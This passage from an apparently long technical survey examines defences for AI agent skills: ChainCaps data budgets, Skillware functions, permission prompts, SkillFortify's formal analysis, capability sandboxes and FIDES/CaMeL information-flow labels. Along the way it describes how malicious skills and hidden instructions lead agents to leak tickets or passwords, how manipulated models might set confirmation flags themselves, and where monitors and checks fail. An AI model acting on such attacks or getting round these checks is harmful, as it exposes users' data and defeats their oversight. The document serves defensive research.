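B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's manifest allows for its outputs. An intersection can only remove destinations, so no chain of tools can give data a destination that one of its sources lacked.

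In the ChainCaps example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary. The user has permitted each of the four calls. But the salaries may be shown only on the user's screen, and the summary inherits that restriction. ChainCaps therefore lets the agent display the summary but blocks the email.

The same rule would keep the support tickets off the chat server. If the tickets' budget includes only the screen and a local folder, the agent can't post the summary, and enforcing this doesn't require working out which skill suggested posting it.

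This protection also blocks harmless work, because ChainCaps can't detect which parts of the context the model used to write an output. Everything the model writes after the tickets enter the context inherits their restriction. If the developer then asks the agent to post the release notes, ChainCaps blocks the post, even if the notes contain nothing from the tickets.

On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, ChainCaps had a false positive rate of 45%. Resetting the context's budget between tasks lowered this to 20%, but the reset is safe only if the restricted text has also left the context. A user can authorise an exception with a signed, single-use token for one action and the data behind it, but this adds another prompt for the user to answer.

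In the main test, which covered 82 tasks and five models, attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without ChainCaps and in 0% to 4.8% with it. Between 96% and 100% of the harmless runs still finished. The results depended on the manifests that describe each tool:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
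| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages suggest that this comparison may have used as few as 11 attacks, but the difference is large. Careless manifests did badly on both measures, so they weren't merely too strict or too loose. ChainCaps also runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, and some of the remaining attacks hid data in shell pipelines or in scripts that ran later. ChainCaps would therefore have little to track when a skill works mainly through the shell.

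### Replacing the text with functions

Another way to make calls traceable is to write the procedure in code instead of leaving the model to work it out. In *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, Peilivanidis (2026) proposes Skillware, a format in which a skill is mainly a Python function with typed inputs. The model decides when to call the function and fills in the inputs, and fixed code carries out the procedure. Each package also contains tests and short instructions for the model.

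The release-notes skill might become two functions, `list_commits(since_tag)` and `post_notes(text, channel)`. A call to `post_notes` identifies the skill it belongs to, so a permission rule could apply to that skill alone. A reviewer could also read the code to see which server it contacts, which the current SKILL.md doesn't specify.

Skillware can require confirmation in code, so that a function acts only if its inputs include `confirmed: true`. This is stronger than an instruction telling the model to check with the user. But if the model sets that value, a manipulated model can set it without asking anyone. To prevent this, the host software would have to set the value after the user answers.

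The format loses much of what made skills popular. If the chat server is down, an agent following prose can email the notes or save them for later, but `post_notes` can only return an error. If a team marks its releases with branches instead of tags, someone has to change the code, whereas a text skill might need one new sentence or none. Skill writers would again need to know how to program, as they did for ChatGPT plugins. Some skills also consist mostly of judgment, such as deciding which changes customers will care about, and that can't be written as a fixed function.

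Peilivanidis reports that small models with Skillware outperformed larger models without it and used up to 84.8% fewer tokens. These are the author's own measurements of reliability and token use, so they don't show how well the format resists a malicious skill. Functions can be combined just as text skills can, so a session with one function that reads tickets and another that posts messages could still leak the tickets.

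### Asking the user

A permission prompt lets the developer decide, and she knows whether she wanted to post today, but it usually shows a command and not what led to it. She may not know what a script contains, whether the text includes something from the tickets, or which skill triggered the action.

Published figures on how people answer these prompts are scarce. Neither the 93% approval rate from one coding agent vendor nor the 84% rate for Android's dialogs shows how many approved requests were excessive. A useful study would mix requests known to be excessive into ordinary work and count how many people refused them. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit approval fatigue, the tendency to stop considering each prompt after seeing too many.

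Fewer prompts could reduce fatigue. TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for running AI systems, reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. That figure doesn't show whether users answered the remaining prompts more carefully.

OpenAI takes some of these decisions away from the user. When its own staff use Codex, an automatic reviewer handles approval requests, letting routine work continue while still stopping riskier actions. OpenAI also keeps a central list of permitted and blocked network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Nobody has to watch the list for it to work, but it applies to destinations, so it has the same difficulty with skills as the other session limits.

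An approval prompt would probably be more useful if it described the data as well as the command. The question "Post a message that may contain support tickets to the release channel?" gives the developer a reason to refuse that isn't visible in the text of a `curl` command. ChainCaps already tracks the information needed for this question, but its tracking is cautious, so the warning would also appear on many messages that contain no ticket data.

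Her answer can also stay in effect after the skill that led to the question has finished, as with SkillGuard's session-wide approvals. Claude Code's sandbox prompts her only for new domains, so once she has approved the chat server for release-notes, a command the agent runs for customer-digest can reach it without another prompt.

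## What can be proved about what a skill may do?

An approval that applied only to the release-notes skill would end when the agent stopped using that skill. In their survey *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, Xu and Yan (2026) list permissions of this kind among seven open challenges. They propose that each skill declare the permissions it requires and that the agent or the user grant them explicitly. They list verification separately, which means confirming that a skill "does what it claims and nothing more".

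These two requests sound alike, but they need different proofs. A resource bound limits what a skill can reach, and a purpose bound limits what it does with that access:

- Resource bound: for every run τ and every access a in τ, a ∈ D.
- Purpose bound: for every run τ under a request p and every action a in τ, Serves(a, p).

D is a list of permitted files, hosts and credentials, so a program can check each access against it. Nobody has defined Serves in a way that a program can check. SkillScope attempts this with its tests of authorisation and necessity, but they rely on a language model's judgment.

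Xu and Yan also propose a framework that concerns both bounds. A new skill goes through up to four gates: a pattern scan, a language model that compares the skill's stated purpose with its instructions, a trial run in a sandbox, and a comparison of the skill's permission manifest with what it did in the trial. The more gates it passes, the more access it gets, from no tools for an unvetted skill to full access for one that a vendor has certified. They present this as a proposal without empirical validation. Even if it works well, a trial shows only what the skill did that time, and the agent may act differently on the next request. Supporting a claim about every run requires either an argument about the skill's code or a barrier that holds whatever the code does.

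### SkillFortify's argument about code

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, makes an argument about code with a tool called SkillFortify. It reads a skill's files without running them and rates the skill's access to each resource on a four-level scale:

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

The sign ⊑ means "allows no more than". WRITE includes READ, and ADMIN adds the right to change other parties' access. These access levels apply separately to eight types of resource: files, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases.

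For each resource r, SkillFortify then compares the level declared in the skill's manifest, D(r), with the level the skill requires, I(r), which it infers from simple rules. A web address implies at least READ on the network, and a POST request implies WRITE. A shell command implies WRITE on the shell, and a reference to an environment variable implies READ on the environment. If several rules apply to one resource, SkillFortify uses the highest level.

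Suppose the author of release-notes adds a posting script and a manifest:

| Resource | Declared, D(r) | Inferred, I(r) | Reason for the inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell | WRITE | WRITE | The skill runs git |
| Environment | READ | READ | The script looks up the chat token |
| Network | READ | WRITE | The script sends a POST request |

SkillFortify reports a violation for the network because the inferred level exceeds the declared one. The author can remove the request or declare WRITE, and most would presumably declare WRITE.

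The soundness theorem covers skills with no violations. In every run of such a skill, any access to a resource r at a level ℓ satisfies

ℓ ⊑ I(r) ⊑ D(r)

The right half is the definition of "no violation". The substantial claim is the left half, that the rules never underestimate what the skill does. Bhardwaj argues for it using abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An analyser of this kind tracks coarse summaries that cover every value the program could produce. The summaries may overstate a harmless skill's access, but a skill that passes stays within its limits. The Astrée analyser used the same method to prove the absence of run-time errors in Airbus flight software.

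Bhardwaj also proves that a skill can't gain authority beyond its declared set of capabilities, D. If every operation in the code stays within D, so does any sequence, branch or loop of those operations, because combining them adds no new ones. A skill that calls another can pass on only capabilities it holds, so authority can shrink along a chain of skills but never grow.

Those proofs cover the code as written. For a running skill, Bhardwaj states a separate theorem that the skill never exceeds D if a sandbox blocks every action that requires a level above D. The theorem relies on object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. A program can hold such a reference from the start, create the resource itself or receive the reference from someone who already has it. In such a system, release-notes could get a reference for posting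 in one channel and couldn't address any other. SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox, and Bhardwaj calls the result a design theorem, meaning a specification for whoever builds one.

### What the theorems assume

SkillFortify can compare the two levels only if the skill declares its capabilities, and most authors leave out even the tool list.

It also has to find every operation. SkillFortify collects commands, web addresses, references to environment variables and blocks of code, but it doesn't trace how a program runs. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover commands that a script assembles from fragments or addresses that it reads from a file.

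The rules must then assign a high enough level to every resource that an operation touches, and some of them seem too lenient. The rule for shell commands raises only the shell's level, although `git log` can write a file. A request that fetches a page counts as READ, but a script can leak a token by putting it in the address it fetches. The scale is also coarse. WRITE on the network covers every host on the internet, so even a flawless proof wouldn't limit release-notes to the chat server.

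Bhardwaj also assumes a perfect sandbox, which no skill can escape unless it holds a capability for doing so. Cryptographers make a similar assumption when they analyse a protocol as if nobody could break its ciphers. In the same model, an attacker can alter skills in transit, publish forgeries and tamper with a marketplace, but can't forge a signature without the key. The run-time theorem also requires that the skill has no ambient authority, that it can't forge capabilities and that the sandbox checks every action. On the developer's laptop, release-notes fails the first of these conditions because its commands inherit all the tokens in her shell.

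The largest exclusion from SkillFortify's guarantee is natural language. SkillFortify searches SKILL.md for commands, addresses and known attack patterns, but Bhardwaj's guarantee doesn't cover how the model interprets the instructions. In the original version of release-notes, which has no scripts, SkillFortify would find two git commands and might mistake the word "write" for a file operation. The phrase "share them with the team" contains no command or address, so SkillFortify would still infer a network level of NONE. A manifest that rules out the network would therefore pass, and the agent could still post the notes with `curl`. The theorem would still hold, because posting was never among the operations that SkillFortify extracted, but the developer would have no bound on what happens in her session.

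### The 540-skill benchmark

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, divided equally among Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and MCP server configurations. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the 270 harmless ones. Even with no false positives among 270 harmless skills, the actual false-positive rate for skills like these could still be as high as 1.4%. At that rate, most warnings would be false in a marketplace where malicious skills are rare.

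Of the 20 malicious skills that SkillFortify missed, 12 relied on a deceptive name that either resembled a popular skill's name or copied that of a company's private skill. An analyser can't recognise these from the skill's own files alone, because it also needs the names of other existing skills. Another three were among the benchmark's 24 prompt injections.

A program generated all the skills and built the harmless ones to use only what they declared, with no unnecessary commands or network access. Real skills keep to such limits less strictly, and Bhardwaj says a sample from real installations would be a harder test. The malicious skills are partly based on the same incidents as SkillFortify's attack patterns, including ClawHavoc, so the tool had an advantage in recognising them.

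SkillFortify's information-flow rule flags skills that contain both base64 encoding and an outside network address. It fired 44 times, always on a skill that the pattern search had already caught. Bhardwaj had expected it to find more, and leaves open whether the technique or the sample explains the result. The rule doesn't track where particular data goes, so this is weak evidence against systems that do.

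The benchmark doesn't test the soundness theorem either. Pattern searches produced the detections, and soundness can't explain the lack of false alarms, because an analyser that overestimates access should raise more of them. A direct test would run the skills that passed and check whether any exceeded its manifest. None of the paper's seven experiments does this.

### What older theory rules out, and what it allows

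Better engineering could close some of SkillFortify's gaps, but no analyser can be right about every script. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that for any non-trivial question about what a program computes, no algorithm answers correctly for every program. A similar argument applies to whether a script ever contacts a server. A script could run any calculation that may never finish and doesn't use the network, and then post the notes to the chat server. It would contact the server only if the calculation finished. An analyser that was always right about such scripts could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing showed was impossible in 1936.

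An analyser must therefore overestimate, miss something or sometimes give no answer. Overestimating is acceptable for a resource bound, since the analyser can treat every network call in the file as reachable. A sandbox avoids the need for prediction, because it can block a connection to another host when the script attempts it.

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman found a similar limit for permissions that can change. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), they modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and rights in the cells. Commands can check for rights, add or remove them, and create new rows and columns. No algorithm can determine, for every set of commands, whether a given right can ever reach a cell that didn't have it, but one can if each command makes only a single elementary change.

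If nothing can add a right during the session, the answer can be read from the table. Release-notes, with its two fixed permissions, is an easy case. The question is harder when a session can create subagents, install further skills and save new approvals. Bhardwaj avoids the hard cases by letting authority shrink but never grow when one skill calls another. Progent's automatic policy updates follow a similar rule.

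In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider examined monitors that watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it. An example is "Contact no host except the chat server." A monitor can't enforce "Post the notes eventually", because the post could still come later in any unfinished run. Strictly speaking, it can't enforce secrecy either, because an output depends on a secret if a different secret would have led to a different output, and a monitor sees only one run.

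SkillScope's necessity test has the same difficulty because it needs a second run. A monitor could apply the authorisation test only if it had a reliable way to decide at each step whether the user had authorised the action.

### A text with no agreed formal meaning

Rice, Harrison and colleagues, and Schneider all worked with programs or rules that have an exact meaning, but only part of a skill has one. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), Metere, a consultant describing his own framework, separates a skill's scripts from the model that reads its prose. A script's programming language determines what the script does, so an analyser can list its possible effects as pairs, such as sending data and the host that receives it. The model's output depends on its weights, everything in its context and some randomness. According to Metere, language-level analysis yields nothing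 useful about it.

If two Python interpreters run the same line differently, programmers can usually check the language's definition to find which one has a bug. Two models may also interpret "share them with the team" differently, with one posting in the release channel and the other emailing five people, but there is no definition for deciding which is right. A new version of a model may read the same file differently, and so may the same model after a longer conversation. One could define the text's meaning as whatever a particular model does with it, but a proof would then have to cover the whole model and would no longer apply after the next update.

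Peilivanidis runs into this gap when defining a Skillware package formally. The code in a package has a type:

ℰ : Sᵢₙ × Θ → Sₒᵤₜ ∪ {⊥}

The function takes valid inputs from Sᵢₙ and the environment's secrets, Θ, and returns either an output of a known form or an error, ⊥. The instructions for the model can be any string of characters, written Σ*, so both "Post the notes in the release channel" and "post everything you can find" are allowed.

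Someone could translate a skill's instructions into a formal specification and prove properties of it. The proof would apply to the specification, but the agent would still follow the original prose.

Metere's solution is to assume that the model may request anything, and to check each request before it reaches a tool. The check refuses any request whose capability isn't on the declared list, so every action it allows uses a declared capability, however the model interprets SKILL.md. This requires the product to intercept every tool call before it takes effect. Metere relies on code analysis to determine what a script does after a call has started it.

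He calls the property to prove capability containment:

Π(τ) ⊆ D

where Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in the run τ. This definition includes requests that the check refused, so a model could break containment just by asking. A version limited to the actions that the agent carried out would be more useful for security.

### Release-notes keeps to its limits and leaks a password

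Suppose a correct sandbox lets the release-notes session read the repository and post to the chat server, and blocks everything else. The resource bound holds for every model and every wording of SKILL.md, because the proof depends only on the sandbox.

In this release, a colleague has removed a database password from a settings file. The skill's author thinks readers like detail and has told the agent to include the full text of small changes. The agent runs `git log -p`, which prints each change, including deleted lines, and posts notes that contain the password. The sandbox records a permitted read followed by a permitted post.

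A narrower list would help. The first thing to try is probably a sandbox that gives the agent the commit messages without the changes. But people sometimes put passwords in commit messages too, and the team may want more detail than the messages provide. In either case, the agent has to read text that may contain a secret and then write text for other people.

Metere derives a limit on leaks, but it counts only which capability a request names. His check reduces each request to one of |D| capability names or a refusal, so its result can carry at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. With two permissions, that is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per request. A post also contains text, which can hold the password and the rest of the file. For the limit to apply to all the data that leaves, the check would have to restrict the text as well.

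### Labels that travel with the data

A permission list specifies where data can come from and go, but not which data may move between those places. Information-flow control adds this restriction through labels that stay attached to the data, much like the budgets in ChainCaps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret.

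*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list who may read the data. When data is combined, only people on every list may read the result. Suppose all five people on the project may read the commit messages, but only the developer and Sam may read the settings file. Only those two may read notes that draw on both. If the policy requires everyone in a channel to be a permitted reader, it blocks posting these notes to a channel that includes anyone else. Notes based only on the messages can go to a channel with just the five project members.

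Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a planner that uses such labels. A planner is the part of an agent that decides which tools to call. FIDES checks the labels before each consequential action. To prevent one restricted document from limiting the rest of the session, FIDES can store the document in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the model needs a fact from the document, a second, quarantined model reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a date or "yes" or "no". The quarantined model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the document can't make it act.

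CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also uses two models. A privileged model writes the agent's plan as a Python program, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks policies before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan, but it may change a value the plan uses, such as a recipient's address. The policy check can still block the message in that case, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes.

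### What labels cost and what they miss

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions also used to test Progent. Without policy checks, every planner compared, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding data in variables wasn't enough by itself.

With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery made it 6.3% less useful on tasks than a basic planner. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, presumably because the basic planner reads everything, so it picks up restrictive labels sooner and has more of its calls blocked. Both models date from 2024, so the figures for current agents may be quite different.

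*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Someone also has to assign the labels and write the policies, and task completion rates don't measure that work.

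Skills are as hard to classify here as they are for Progent. Costa and colleagues assume that system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the release-notes skill gets the same trust, integrity labels don't protect against a malicious author. If it doesn't, CaMeL would pass the skill to the quarantined model, which could summarise the procedure but couldn't make the agent follow it, so the skill would be safe but useless. Confidentiality labels still help when the skill is trusted, because who may read the settings file doesn't depend on who wrote the plan.

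That protection depends on which data gets which label. The output of `git log -p` mixes commit messages with the changes themselves. If the whole repository has one label, the password has the same permitted readers as everything else. A stricter label for the repository would protect the password but also block harmless notes.

Release notes also describe a repository to people who may not be able to read it. If the channel includes a customer, correct labels would block all the notes until someone approved an exception. FIDES can relax a label when the quarantined model's answer has a restricted form. A version number might qualify, but a paragraph of prose could contain a password. The developer would have to read the notes before the agent posts them, or rely on a secrets filter that may miss some.

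Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce safety properties and explicit secrecy, which they consider enough to stop most practical injection attacks. Explicit secrecy covers data that passes directly from one value to another, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's actions. If a skill posts "release delayed" only when a private file lists an unfixed security flaw, the post can reveal that the flaw exists without containing any text from the file.

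Labels also don't record what the developer wanted from a particular request. If she asks for a private draft and the agent posts it, every label may still be correct.
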